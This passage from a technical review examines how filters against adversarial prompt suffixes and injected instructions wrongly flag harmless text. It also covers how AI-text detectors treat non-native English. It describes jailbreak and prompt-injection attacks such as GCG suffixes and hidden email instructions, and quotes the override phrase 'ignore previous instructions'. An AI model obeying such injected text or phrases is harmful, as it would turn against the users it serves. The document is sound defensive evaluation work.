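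Shi and colleagues tested a perplexity filter on a narrower task, which was to detect hidden instructions in emails that Google's Gemini models read for a user. The filter scored only the email, not the user's request. They set the threshold to give a particular false positive rate on harmless emails, then measured the share of attack emails that the filter detected. The results below are for beam search, the only attack they tested that produces unreadable strings.

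| Target of the attack | Attack emails detected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 75% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68% | 1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with attacks developed on the smaller model Gemma 2 | 90% | 0.56% |

(Elsewhere, the report gives Flash's false positive rate as 1% instead of 0%.) The filter detected none of the attacks from two other methods, which generate ordinary language.

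These false positive rates are low, but they apply to a narrow kind of text. Shi and colleagues describe their harmless test set as 1,000 spam emails. Even if the filter flags none of 1,000 emails, the true rate for similar emails could be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence), and the result sets no limit for other kinds of text. Spam is mostly written to be read quickly by strangers, and it probably contains less code and fewer formulas than an engineer's or scientist's email.

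Shi and colleagues expect code, web addresses and mathematics to cause false positives, but they did not measure how often the filter flags them. They also warn that a single threshold or window size may not suit prompts on every topic. The best window size varies between tests. Twenty tokens worked best for the Gemini emails, but Alshaalan and Rodrigues found it the worst of five sizes on all six of their models. Their best size was one, ten or fifteen tokens, depending on the model.

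A false positive rate measured on emails may be a poor guide to the rate on other material. In *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), one trained detector flagged 1.2% of harmless emails but 30.1% and 66.9% of harmless outputs from software tools in two collections. A perplexity filter works differently and might do better or worse on the same outputs.

The acceptable false positive rate also depends on how many texts the filter checks. Shi and colleagues call a rate of 1% high, although it is much lower than the rates with the AdvBench thresholds. If an assistant reads 50 harmless emails a day, a filter with a 1% rate would wrongly flag one every two days.

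### Few results by language or type of content

Tests that report a perplexity filter's false positive rate separately for each language are hard to find, even from 2025 and 2026. The closest is by Alshaalan and Rodrigues, who took half of their 1,012 harmless prompts from TyDiQA, a collection of questions in several languages, and half from OpenOrca, a set of instructions. They tuned each filter's threshold to maximise the F1 score, which, unlike F2, weights missed attacks and false alarms equally.

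With LLaMA-2-7B as the reference model, the best windowed filter had an F1 score of 0.74, and 34% of the prompts it flagged were harmless. Since the test had equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, this implies that the filter caught about 84% of the attacks and flagged about 43% of the harmless prompts. The rate of false positives should be lower on ordinary traffic, because the researchers matched these harmless prompts to fluent attacks by perplexity. Their main results don't report the multilingual questions separately, so they don't show whether most of the false positives came from those questions. The researchers also built a detector that looks for a lasting shift in the model's uncertainty, and they recommend that anyone who uses it check its false positives across languages and domains.

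*Broken-Token* tests a related filter, which flags text as enciphered when its tokens contain too few characters on average. The researchers chose thresholds between 2.69 and 2.92 characters per token using about 20,000 English prompts and their enciphered versions, on which the filter was more than 99% accurate. It was much worse at telling ordinary text from enciphered text in Chinese and Arabic, which also have few characters per token. The English thresholds would have been of little use in either language without a second check, which the researchers added to recognise such scripts. Perplexity filters don't necessarily make the same mistake, since GPT-2, for example, gives Russian a lower perplexity than English.

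The tests also provide few results by type of content. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* reports a separate false positive rate for each of its seven tasks, but each task also had its own threshold, and none involved program code or mathematics. Alon and Kamfonas plotted the perplexities of their seven datasets separately, including the Python instructions, but reported the filters' scores only for the whole mixture.

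Measuring these rates would require only ordinary messages and a fixed threshold, with no attacks. To estimate a rate of about 1% to within half a percentage point, a tester would need roughly 1,500 messages for each language or type of content. A company that runs a chatbot in many languages receives far more than that, but public collections with enough everyday messages may be harder to find for smaller languages.

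## How trained classifiers mistake unfamiliar text for optimised text

A designer can build a perplexity filter without examples of attacks, but training a discriminator requires examples of both natural and optimised text. Alon and Kamfonas trained one on only perplexity and length. Most discriminators take the text itself as input, so they can also learn differences between the two sets of examples that are unrelated to attacks.

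### What the score of a discriminator means

A discriminator gives each text x a score D(x) between 0 and 1. Training pushes the score up on optimised examples and down on natural ones, usually with a penalty of −log D(x) for an optimised example and −log(1 − D(x)) for a natural one. Let p_opt(x) be the probability that a random optimised example is x, and p_nat(x) the same for a random natural example. If the two classes are equally large, the average penalty at x is proportional to

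−p_opt(x) · log D(x) − p_nat(x) · log(1 − D(x))

and it is smallest when

D(x) = p_opt(x) / (p_opt(x) + p_nat(x))

The output of an ideal discriminator, D = Λ/(1 + Λ), is a rescaling of the likelihood ratio Λ = p_opt/p_nat. It therefore depends on a text's probability both as optimised text (p_opt) and as ordinary language (p_nat), whereas a perplexity filter uses only p_nat.

The trouble is that p_nat describes the natural examples in the training data, not all human writing. Suppose that the algorithm would produce a certain request in Kannada with probability 10⁻⁸, and that the request has a probability of 10⁻⁹ in the natural training data, which contain almost no Kannada. The ideal score is then

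10⁻⁸ / (10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁹) ≈ 0.91

Among the people who use the chatbot, the same request might have a probability of 10⁻⁶, which would make the score about 0.01. The classifier's calculation is correct in both cases, but the first uses evidence from the wrong population.

Training on equal classes also makes the score overstate the chance that a text is an attack when attacks are rare. If one message in 1,000 is an attack, a text with a likelihood ratio of 10 has about a 1% chance of being one, but its score is 0.91. Language identifiers, which classify texts by language, have the same problem when extra examples of rare languages are added to their training data. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (2026) describes an identifier that finds 9,900 of the 10,000 web documents in a rare language. With a false positive rate of 0.01%, it would also pick out 10 million wrong documents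 from a collection of 100 billion.

In practice, the training data may not include the Kannada request or anything like it. If the request has a probability of 10⁻⁹, a training set of 50,000 natural texts almost certainly doesn't contain it. Where neither class has examples, the formula doesn't determine the score, because training penalised no output there. The classifier instead extrapolates from whatever features the text shares with the training examples.

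A classifier's scores on text unlike its training data can depend on the random seed used in training. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained DistilBERT, a small language model, five times to detect injected instructions, changing only the seed. On harmless prompts similar to the training data, the false positive rate averaged 2.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. On harmless texts from the European Court of Human Rights, a source absent from the training data, it averaged 25%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Unfamiliar text did not always raise the rate, which averaged only 0.2% on medical questions, also absent from the training data.

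### Adversarial Suffix Filtering

Khachaturov and Mullins (2025), in *Adversarial Suffix Filtering*, built a discriminator for nonsense strings that follow a readable request. The filter handles each message in four steps:

1. A segmentation model splits the message into pieces of roughly a sentence each. It does not rely on punctuation alone, so it can often separate a nonsense string from the request before it.
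2. A classifier based on BERT, a small language model from Google, labels each piece separately as natural or as part of an optimised string.
3. Fixed rules correct some of the labels. A flagged piece between two natural ones becomes natural, because attack strings rarely work in the middle of normal text. A piece that consists only of the word "question" or "answer" also becomes natural.
4. The filter deletes the pieces that are still flagged and passes the rest to the chatbot.

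The optimised examples were 419,429 different strings produced by GCG and two programs based on it. The natural examples were the 52,000 instructions in Alpaca, which Stanford researchers generated with an OpenAI model. Khachaturov and Mullins attached each string to a random instruction and used about 70% of the data for training. In the formula above, p_nat is therefore the density of Alpaca's instructions, which are mostly tidy English requests, and a real user's message counts as natural to the extent that it resembles them.

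On test segments held back from training, the classifier had an F1 score of 98.4%, or about three errors for every 100 optimised segments it caught. But the natural test segments also came from Alpaca, so the score doesn't measure how the classifier handles error logs, Kannada or even hastily typed English.

Testing a classifier on the same sources it was trained on can greatly overstate its performance. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers on the internal activations of language models to recognise malicious prompts from 18 datasets. With Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, but 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn. Eleven of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a classifier could often get the label right by recognising the dataset. Adversarial Suffix Filtering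 has the same weakness to a greater degree. The source always determines the label, because all its natural examples come from one collection and all its optimised ones from one family of attacks.

The exemptions for "question" and "answer" show how narrow this idea of natural text is. Both are common English words, yet Khachaturov and Mullins had to add a rule by hand to stop the filter from deleting them. These words often stand alone as labels in test prompts, but probably rarely do in Alpaca's instructions. The rule would not help with the German labels "Frage" and "Antwort", or with "Customer" and "Agent" in a help-desk transcript.

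The rule about isolated pieces has gaps too. It would clear a single web address in the middle of a message, but not a piece at the beginning or end, where people often paste a log or a table. It also fails when two neighbouring pieces are flagged, and it can't apply to a message with only one piece.

Code may be particularly likely to be mistaken for optimised text, although Khachaturov and Mullins did not test it separately. Optimised strings often contain fragments of code. One of the paper's examples includes a stray bracket, a dollar sign and a reference to Django, a toolkit for building websites. If such fragments are common in the optimised examples and rare in Alpaca, the classifier can lower its training error by treating them as signs of an attack.

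Khachaturov and Mullins ran standard benchmarks with and without the filter to measure its effect on legitimate use. Accuracy fell most on WinoGrande, where a model must work out which of two things a sentence refers to, and HellaSwag, where it must choose the most sensible continuation of a passage.

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | −5.1% | −3.9% |
| HellaSwag | −3.4% | −3.0% |
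| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | −0.2% | −0.3% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −0.5% | −1.5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +0.8% | −0.6% |

They consider these changes minimal, but the share of damaged prompts can be much larger than the drop in accuracy, because a model can still guess the answer. WinoGrande questions, for example, have two possible answers. If a model gets 75% of the intact questions right and 50% of the damaged ones, a fall in accuracy from 75% to 70% means that the filter has damaged a fifth of the questions.

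In return, the filter stopped most attacks. For example, it cut the success rate of one attack on Llama 2 from 81.1% to 1.8%. But it deleted the whole text of 2.9% of the attacked prompts, including the plain-English request, either because it misclassified the request as an attack string or because the segmentation had not separated the two.

Khachaturov and Mullins warn that the classifier may flag harmless prompts with unusual phrasing or tokens, and that users who often write unconventionally may need new rules or a retrained classifier. They tuned the filter to flag too much rather than too little. They leave multilingual use to future work because the signs that separate pieces of text differ between languages.

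### Why silent deletion differs from a refusal

A user who gets a refusal knows that something went wrong and can rephrase the request. Shire and Kim point out that a block by a filter is harder to recover from because the message never reaches the model. But the user can still see that the system rejected it. If the filter instead deletes part of the message without telling the user, the chatbot answers the shortened version as though it were complete.

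Sometimes the deletion is obvious. If someone asks for a translation of a Kannada sentence and the filter deletes the sentence, the chatbot will probably ask for it, and the user is likely to paste it again, with the same result. A deletion is more dangerous when the remaining message still makes sense. If a nurse asks for a summary of a patient's notes and the filter removes two lines of drug names and doses, the summary may read well but leave out the medication.

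Silent deletion also hides errors from the company that runs the filter. Users can't complain about deletions they don't know about, and the company has no refusals to count. To find the errors, it would have to record what the filter deletes and have someone check a sample.

If a filter deletes a passage that did not matter, the user still gets a useful answer, whereas blocking would lose the whole message. Adversarial Suffix Filtering also has a mode that raises an alert instead of deleting anything. A chatbot could use the alert to show the user the suspicious passage and ask whether to keep it.

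### Single words that trigger a flag

Researchers have studied false positives in more detail for classifiers that look for injected instructions. These are readable commands, such as "ignore previous instructions", that an attacker puts into a message or hides in a document. The error rates of these classifiers do not carry over to filters that look for optimised nonsense. But both kinds of classifier learn from labelled attacks and harmless text, so they can fail in a similar way.

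One such failure is shortcut learning, in which a classifier relies on a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not make a text an attack. If the word "ignore" occurs in 20% of the attacks and 0.1% of the harmless examples, the ideal score for a text containing it, based on that word alone, is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.001), or more than 0.99. A programmer's question about whether she can ignore a warning in her code would get the same score as an attack containing the word.

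Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a test set called NotInject to measure this effect. They found candidate trigger words by comparing how often words appear in attacks and in harmless prompts, and used a language model and three human reviewers to narrow the list to 113. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then wrote 339 harmless sentences, with equal numbers containing one, two and three of these words. Li and Liu checked that the sentences were harmless, so any sentence a classifier flags is a false positive. The table compares results on NotInject with results on other harmless text and on attacks.

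| Classifier | Other harmless texts flagged | NotInject sentences flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 73.2% | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 94.7% | 91.5% |
| Fmops | 65.4% | 94.4% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 43.4% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 12.4% | 53.2% |

The first three classifiers flagged most harmless text of any kind, so trigger words explain only part of their errors. The results for ProtectAI v2 are better evidence of a shortcut, because it flagged 24% of the sentences with one trigger word, 52% of those with two and 54% of those with three. Li and Liu also found that it gave extremely high weight to the word "ignore" when it classified the question about the code warning.

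Newer models make far fewer of these errors. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the safety classifier Qwen3Guard flagged no NotInject sentences with one trigger word and 3.5% of those with three. Another safety classifier, Granite, flagged 1.8% and 10.6%. Each group has only 113 sentences, so 3.5% is four errors. These models detect harmful content in general, so they may depend less on the vocabulary of injected instructions.

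### Retraining on hard harmless examples

To remove the shortcut, Li and Liu developed a retraining method and used it to build their own classifier, InjecGuard. They trained a classifier in the usual way and then gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the classifier flagged revealed a bias. They then used GPT-4o-mini to write 1,000 harmless sentences containing these tokens and trained the classifier again from scratch with the new sentences included.

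The share of NotInject sentences flagged fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, and the share of attacks caught rose slightly. Adding more sentences lowered the false positive rate further, but the classifier then missed more attacks:

| Harmless sentences added | NotInject sentences flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7% | 76.0% |
| 500 | 25.4% | 80.6% |
| 1,000 | 12.7% | 77.4% |
| 2,000 | 7.4% | 71.1% |

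Retraining the classifier from scratch mattered, because the existing classifier still flagged 31.9% of NotInject after further training with the new sentences.

Li and Liu had earlier made the problem worse by adding 435 attacks in 17 formats, including CSV tables, log files and code, to the training data. The classifier became better at catching attacks, but the share of NotInject sentences it flagged rose from 24.8% to 35.7%. A classifier trained on attacks in new formats can learn to flag the format itself unless the training data also contain enough harmless examples of it.

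The improvement on NotInject probably overstates the benefit for real users, because the same language model wrote the test sentences and the new training sentences from the same kind of prompt. To test what happens when the source differs, Shire and Kim collected 872 harmless prompts from public datasets, on topics such as security and system instructions, and wrote another 600 to resemble attacks. They then retrained two classifiers with 419 additional harmless examples similar in style to the 600.

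| Classifier | Test prompts | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | Written by the researchers | 48.1% | 0.1% |
| DeBERTa | From public datasets | 31.4% | 31.0% |
| DistilBERT | Written by the researchers | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| DistilBERT | From public datasets | 46.1% | 39.0% |

Retraining almost eliminated the false positives on prompts similar to the new examples, but made little or no difference to those on prompts from public datasets. Varying the number of new examples from 100 to 419 did not change this. Shire and Kim did not try new examples that matched the public prompts, which might have worked better.

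A higher threshold would not have solved the problem of false positives, because most of one DeBERTa classifier's errors were far above the usual threshold of 0.5. Before retraining, it gave 32.1% of the difficult harmless prompts a score of at least 0.9 and 62.8% a score of at most 0.1. Sentence structure was partly responsible for the errors. Among the public prompts, DeBERTa flagged 59% of those with constructions such as "act as a…" and 25% of the others. People use such constructions in ordinary requests, such as asking a chatbot to play an interviewer.

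Kholkar and Ahuja (2025), in *CAPTURE*, trained a separate classifier for each use. They had GPT-4o write attacks and harmless requests for six kinds of assistant, and include NotInject's trigger words in the harmless ones. The share of harmless requests that ProtectAI v2 flagged ranged from 27% for a Python assistant to 82% for a travel assistant. Kholkar and Ahuja's own classifiers, trained for Python, films and stocks, flagged at most 2.1% and missed at most 0.2% of the attacks. However, GPT-4o had written both the training and the test examples. On NotInject, the new method flagged 21% of the sentences, more than InjecGuard did.

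Some of the other results in *CAPTURE* are hard to believe, which makes them poor evidence about the two classifiers involved, InjecGuard and Fmops. For five of the six assistants, InjecGuard flagged more than 98% of the harmless requests and missed more than 98% of the attacks. Swapping its labels would have made it almost perfect, which suggests a mistake in how the test was run. Fmops missed every attack, although it had caught 93.5% of the attacks in Li and Liu's test.

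*Passing the Test You Trained On* is more informative about InjecGuard. It tested PIGuard on harmless outputs from software tools, and PIGuard gave the same scores as InjecGuard on every input. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the outputs in one collection, enough to interrupt 60% of the tasks. It gave the maximum score of 1.00 to a message that confirmed a password change and contained no instruction. Formatting was part of the cause. PIGuard flagged 24.6% of passages from README files, which describe software projects, but only 5.6% after tables, links and other markup were removed.

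Better training data can prevent such errors. A 2026 detector from Horizon-Labs, trained on documents and tool outputs with planted instructions, flagged none of the harmless outputs in the same collection and 0.7% in another. With the threshold set for a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 82% and 100% of the attacks, respectively. Its training data contained none of the test attacks that the study searched for, so it had not simply memorised them. However, the data did include inputs of the same form, which PIGuard's training data lacked.

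### Code, dialects and other languages

Published false positive rates on code, dialects or other languages are hard to find for classifiers that detect gibberish or judge whether a sentence is acceptable. The nearest measurements come from classifiers built for other purposes.

Shire and Kim tested their detectors of injected instructions on harmless examples from public software projects. DistilBERT flagged only 2.9% of them, and a simpler classifier based on words and word pairs flagged 0.4%. But DistilBERT also missed more than half of the attacks written for a programming context, so it seems to have treated most text about code as harmless. A discriminator trained on optimised strings full of code fragments could make the opposite mistake and flag harmless code as optimised.

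*Dolma* (2024), which describes a large collection of text for training language models, reports a test of the filter used to keep English documents. The researchers ran it on spoken and written English from nine countries, so every rejection was an error. A majority of the documents passed even when the required score was 0.90, but that could still mean that nearly half were wrongly rejected. The filter also only had to recognise English, not judge whether it looked natural.

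The 84 multilingual sentences in NotInject could have provided some evidence on other languages, but Li and Liu report their results by number of trigger words, not by language. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested an AI-text detector on web pages from before 2022, when machine-written pages were still rare. The researchers had set the detector's thresholds for a false positive rate of 1% on standard samples of human text, but it flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of the bilingual ones.

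## Non-native English writing and detectors of machine-generated text

Researchers have measured false positives on learner English far more often than on code or dialects, but almost always with AI-text detectors, which tend to flag predictable text. The results range from severe bias to none. Some of the disagreement comes from thresholds and some from learner English itself, because a small vocabulary makes a text more predictable while errors make it less predictable.

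### The 2023 study of TOEFL essays

The debate began when Liang and colleagues ran seven public detectors on 91 TOEFL essays from a Chinese educational forum and 88 essays by American eighth-graders from a public collection for research on automatic grading. The TOEFL is an English test that many universities require of foreign applicants. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones as machine-generated. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven.

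All seven detectors flagged 18 of the 91 essays. If their errors were independent, an average false positive rate of 61% would lead to at most 91 × 0.61⁷, or about three, unanimous flags. Something about the 18 essays must have misled all the detectors, and the most likely cause is perplexity, which was significantly lower in these essays than in the other 73. A teacher who checks one detector's result with another therefore learns less than if the detectors' errors were independent.

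To test this explanation, Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to improve the word choices in the TOEFL essays so that they sounded more like a native speaker's. They also asked it to simplify the vocabulary of the American essays as if a non-native speaker had written them.

| Essays | Flagged before rewriting | Flagged after rewriting | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOEFL, vocabulary enriched | 61% | 12% | Rose |
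| American, vocabulary simplified | 5% | 57% | Fell |

A flag on a rewritten essay is not clearly a false positive, since ChatGPT chose some of the words. After ChatGPT's rewriting, flags became more common for the American essays and much rarer for the TOEFL essays. Recognition of ChatGPT's wording could explain the rise but not the drop. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that these detectors responded to predictable word choice, though they don't prove that word choice explains the whole gap between the two groups.

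The gap between 5% and 61% is too large to be due to chance, even with only about 90 essays in each group. The makeup of the groups is a bigger problem than the small sample, which is the usual objection to the study. The writers differed in age, country and task as well as native language, and people whose essays end up on a forum may not be typical test takers. Liang and colleagues add that most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, so newer ones might behave differently.

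The conditions of writing can change a detector's score even when the writer stays the same. Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, had models from four families write Russian texts for 45 tasks, varying the wording of the instructions for each task, and then compared texts by the same model for the same task on four measures of how machine-like a text is. The wording of the instructions shifted all four measures, three in one direction and one in the other. A gap between exam essays and school essays could therefore partly reflect differences in the writing task.

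### Sixteen detectors on American school essays

*Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study that avoids several of these problems. It uses 41,743 persuasive essays by American students in grades 6 to 12, including 10,664 by students whose schools had classified them as English learners. All the essays come from the same school system and the same type of assignment, so the two groups are far more alike than in the 2023 study. The researchers, who work at the security company Pindrop, tested sixteen detection systems, counting variants with different training data or reference models as separate systems.

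One study used a regression to predict each system's errors from whether the student was an English learner, the student's gender, race and economic situation, and the essay's length and perplexity. With the other factors held constant, ten systems were significantly more likely to flag learners' essays, two were significantly less likely, and four showed no significant difference. The effect was small in most cases. Among the ten systems biased against learners, learner status accounted for at least 5% of what the regression explained in only four.

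Holding perplexity constant makes these results harder to interpret. If a detector flags learners because their writing is predictable, the regression attributes the effect to perplexity rather than learner status. The unadjusted gaps include every cause, so they are closer to what a student would experience. The table gives these gaps for seven of the systems. The AUROC column shows how well each system distinguishes student essays from machine-written ones.

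| System | AUROC | Average score of learners' essays minus that of other essays |
|---|---|---|
| Desklib | 0.994 | 0.001 |
| Glimpse | 0.948 | 0.047 |
| Binoculars | 0.907 | 0.010 |
| BiScope (trained on essays) | 0.805 | 0.016 |
| Ghostbuster | 0.667 | 0.143 |
| DeTeCtive (trained on the MAGE dataset) | 0.477 | 0.180 |
| ZipPy | 0.262 | 0.135 |

Of the sixteen systems, only Ghostbuster, this version of DeTeCtive and ZipPy had a gap above 0.05. All three were also poor detectors on these essays, and two were worse than guessing. Stowe and colleagues found a similar pattern overall. When a system's AUROC was higher, student characteristics, length and perplexity together tended to predict its errors less well (a correlation of about −0.49). A school that picks a detector that works well on its own kind of essay will therefore probably also get less bias against learners, although sixteen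 systems are few for such a correlation.

Seven systems were significantly more likely to flag essays by non-White learners than the rest of the essays, while only one was significantly more likely to flag essays by White learners. This difference may partly reflect sample size, because there were 9,443 essays by non-White learners and only 1,221 by White learners, and the gap must be larger to reach significance in a smaller group.

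Stowe and colleagues also asked three experts to distinguish student essays from chatbot-written continuations. The experts showed no significant bias, but their accuracy was between 45% and 53%, about chance. Verdicts that close to chance were unlikely to favour any group, so they don't show that a competent human reader would be fairer than a detector.

### Default thresholds and short messages in dialect

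A poorly chosen threshold can create a gap that a better one would nearly remove. In *BAID*, Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025) tested four open detectors at their default thresholds. All three work at Superhuman, the company behind the writing assistant Grammarly. They used about 4,000 essays by learners and about 4,000 by other students, all from ASAP 2.0, one of the three collections that Stowe and colleagues combined.

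| Detector | Learners' essays flagged | Other students' essays flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Desklib | 23% | 15% |
| RADAR | 37% | 35% |
| E5-small | 80% | 76% |
| ZipPy | 83% | 77% |

All four detectors flagged English learners' writing more often, but for three of them this difference is a minor part of the problem. A detector that flags 76% of ordinary school essays is too unreliable to use on anyone's writing.

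Desklib had almost no gap in the study by Stowe and colleagues, who set its threshold on a sample from a collection that includes essays by the same population of students. Their results imply that Desklib flagged only about 2% of human essays at that threshold, which left little room for a difference between groups. At the default threshold, it flagged many more human essays, and the additional errors fell more heavily on learners. The change in threshold probably explains the different results, but the two studies may also have used different versions of the program.

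Basu and colleagues also tested tweets and text messages in three varieties of English. The table omits RADAR because its reported precision and recall on these messages are inconsistent with each other.

| Human-written messages | Flagged by Desklib | Flagged by E5-small | Flagged by ZipPy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore English | 74% | 65% | 2% |
| African American English | 80% | 29% | 2% |
| Standard American English | 65% | 3% | 1% |

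ZipPy passed practically all the machine-written messages, so its low false positive rates are not evidence of fairness. E5-small did even worse on Singapore English, flagging 65% of the human messages and only 9% of the machine-written ones. Desklib had high false positive rates on all three varieties, which suggests that short texts are hard to classify in any dialect. Dialect seems to add to the difficulty, but the messages come from different collections and differ in more than dialect.

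The Desklib detector flagged 88% of sentences in youth slang and 59% of sentences with the same content in standard English. Slang is usually less predictable to a language model than standard English, so a detector that only penalised predictable text should have flagged the standard English more often. Trained detectors can evidently also react to text that differs from the human writing in their training data.

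### Tests that found little or no bias

Soon after the 2023 study, Turnitin, whose software many universities use to check student work, reported that its detector showed no such bias on a larger number of longer texts. Turnitin sells this detector, so the result needs independent confirmation. *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* (2023) notes that Liang and colleagues had not tested Turnitin's product, and concludes that there was not yet enough evidence to say that detectors in general are biased. It still considers such a bias plausible, because non-native speakers may keep more closely to standard syntax.

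*Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) argues that carefully developed detectors are not necessarily biased against non-native speakers, citing a test on another dataset. This fits the results for Desklib. Unlike a teacher using a public detector, a testing organisation has thousands of essays on the same questions from native and non-native speakers, and can train a detector and set its threshold on the kind of text the detector will check.

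One study appears to find the opposite bias. Li and Wan's *Who Writes What* (2025) used essays by 2,569 people, nearly all Asian learners of English, and had twelve language models write matching essays in the role of each person. It tested ten detectors, with each threshold adjusted to flag 5% of human texts. Language proficiency significantly affected the accuracy of all ten. Binoculars had an adjusted accuracy of 94% to 95% for learners and 90% for native speakers.

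These figures are weak evidence about false positives, because a machine wrote twelve of every thirteen texts in the study. If a detector flagged 65% of the learners' own essays instead of 5%, its accuracy on the texts attributed to learners would fall by less than five percentage points (60/13). The differences that Li and Wan report may therefore mainly reflect how easily detectors recognise a model that imitates a learner. The comparison is weaker still because only 73 of the writers were native speakers.

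Smirnov measured false positives separately from missed machine text and found that learners were among the groups least often wrongly flagged. With the threshold set to catch 90% of machine text from familiar generators, a detector built on the language model ELECTRA flagged about 0.1% of essays from an English exam for learners, compared with 8% of formal essays by native speakers. But when the threshold was set to catch 90% of text from unfamiliar generators, the ELECTRA version of the classifiers that Smirnov trained with fairness in mind flagged 46% of the learners' essays, while the versions built on two other language models flagged at most 13%.

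Independent tests of current commercial detectors on learner English are hard to find. Kirichenko cites a 2025 audit of four detectors on 1,992 passages from other kinds of writing. Open detectors flagged up to 78% of the human passages, and only one commercial system could still catch machine text when the false positive rate was limited to 0.5%. Because products differ this much, it is unwise to apply results for open detectors to commercial ones, or the reverse.

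### Manuscripts before and after professional editing

*Style as a Confound* (2026) compares different versions of the same document rather than groups of writers, whose results might differ for reasons other than their English. Hyeonchu Park, Gahye Jeong and Bugeun Kim took 135,389 manuscripts by non-native writers, mostly academic papers and application essays, and compared each with the version that a native-speaking editor had corrected. The median amount of text deleted and added was 17.5% of the original length. Jeong works for Wordvice, which edited and supplied the manuscripts and has a commercial interest in how detectors treat edited text.

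The manuscripts include 104,752 from 2018 to 2022, which a chatbot almost certainly did not write. The 13 detectors' false positive rates on these originals ranged from about 0% to 100%. The table lists some of these rates, along with the average change in a machine score that runs from 0 to 1.

| Detector | Originals flagged | Edited versions flagged | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
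| Log-rank (how high each token ranks among the model's guesses) | 100.0% | 100.0% | +0.001 |
| Entropy (how uncertain the model is at each token) | 99.8% | 99.9% | +0.017 |
| RoBERTa | 92.7% | 94.4% | +0.018 |
| RADAR | 75.8% | 70.1% | −0.044 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 24.7% | 30.1% | +0.038 |
| MAGE | 21.9% | 8.9% | −0.130 |
| BiScope | 1.9% | 1.3% | −0.021 |
| Binoculars | 0.1% | 0.1% | +0.003 |

(Some rates differ elsewhere in the paper. RADAR, for example, also appears with 88.3% for the originals.)

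The extreme rates reveal more about the thresholds than about non-native writers. The researchers converted every detector's output to the same scale and flagged all texts with a score above 0.5. For the detector based on average log-likelihood, which flagged more than 99% of the manuscripts, the conversion is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−2 · (average log-probability + 5)))

The score exceeds 0.5 whenever the average surprise per token is below 5, or perplexity is below e⁵ (about 148). GPT-2 gives ordinary English sentences a perplexity of about 50, so this rule would flag most English prose, whoever wrote it. The false positive rate of GLTR, a detector that uses token ranks, also depends heavily on the threshold. In figures that Li and Wan reproduce from the RAID benchmark, GLTR flagged 99.3% of human texts at a threshold of 0.5, 21% at 0.75 and 0.05% at 0.95.

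Thresholds do not fully explain the much higher rates on the manuscripts, however. On RAID, RADAR flagged 3.5% of human texts at the same threshold of 0.5, and a RoBERTa detector flagged 6.6%. Academic style, non-native English, and a difference in how the two studies interpreted the classifiers' outputs may all have contributed. These causes cannot be separated without manuscripts by native speakers for comparison.

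The changes in score are more informative, because both versions of a document have the same author and content. On average, all four detectors based on simple token statistics gave the edited version a higher machine score, which means editing made the text more predictable. MAGE, RADAR and BiScope gave it a lower score. For most detectors, heavier editing changed the score further in the same direction. MAGE's score fell by an average of 0.03 in the least edited fifth of the documents and 0.21 in the most edited fifth.

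Paying for editing may thus make a researcher more or less likely to be flagged, depending on which detector a journal uses. The average change was small for most detectors, and the amount of editing explained at most about 4% of the variation in score changes. The effects were also smaller for manuscripts from 2023 onwards, possibly because many writers had polished their text with a chatbot before sending it to the editors.

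### Vocabulary and errors push in opposite directions

Professional editors change vocabulary, grammar and sentence structure at once, so Smirnov isolated the effect of grammar with minimal corrections that kept the content and roughly the length of each essay. Correcting non-native essays raised their machine score by 0.15 to 0.21, about three times as much as for native writing that was already fluent. To check that editing alone was not the cause, Smirnov made similar edits to newspaper articles that were already correct, and their scores hardly changed. The effect has a limit, since heavily garbled text looked machine-written again.

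This result can be reconciled with the 2023 study, in which making the essays sound more native lowered the number of flags, because the two studies changed different things. ChatGPT had replaced common words with less common ones, while Smirnov's corrections removed errors and left the vocabulary largely as it was. A simple calculation shows how the two effects combine. Suppose that a native speaker's essay has an average surprise of 3.4 per token, for a perplexity of 30. A learner's simpler words and constructions lower the average to 3.0, but an error adds 6 to the surprise of each token it affects.

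| Tokens affected by errors | Average surprise | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 | 20 |
| 5% | 3.3 | 27 |
| 10% | 3.6 | 37 |
| 15% | 3.9 | 49 |

The learner's essay is more predictable than the native speaker's if fewer than about 7% of its tokens (0.4/6) contain errors, and less predictable if more do. The numbers are invented, but the pattern agrees with the experiments, in which enriching the vocabulary raised perplexity and correcting errors lowered it. A detector that penalises predictable text would then be most likely to flag learners who write correct but simple English, including those who run a spelling and grammar checker before handing in their work.

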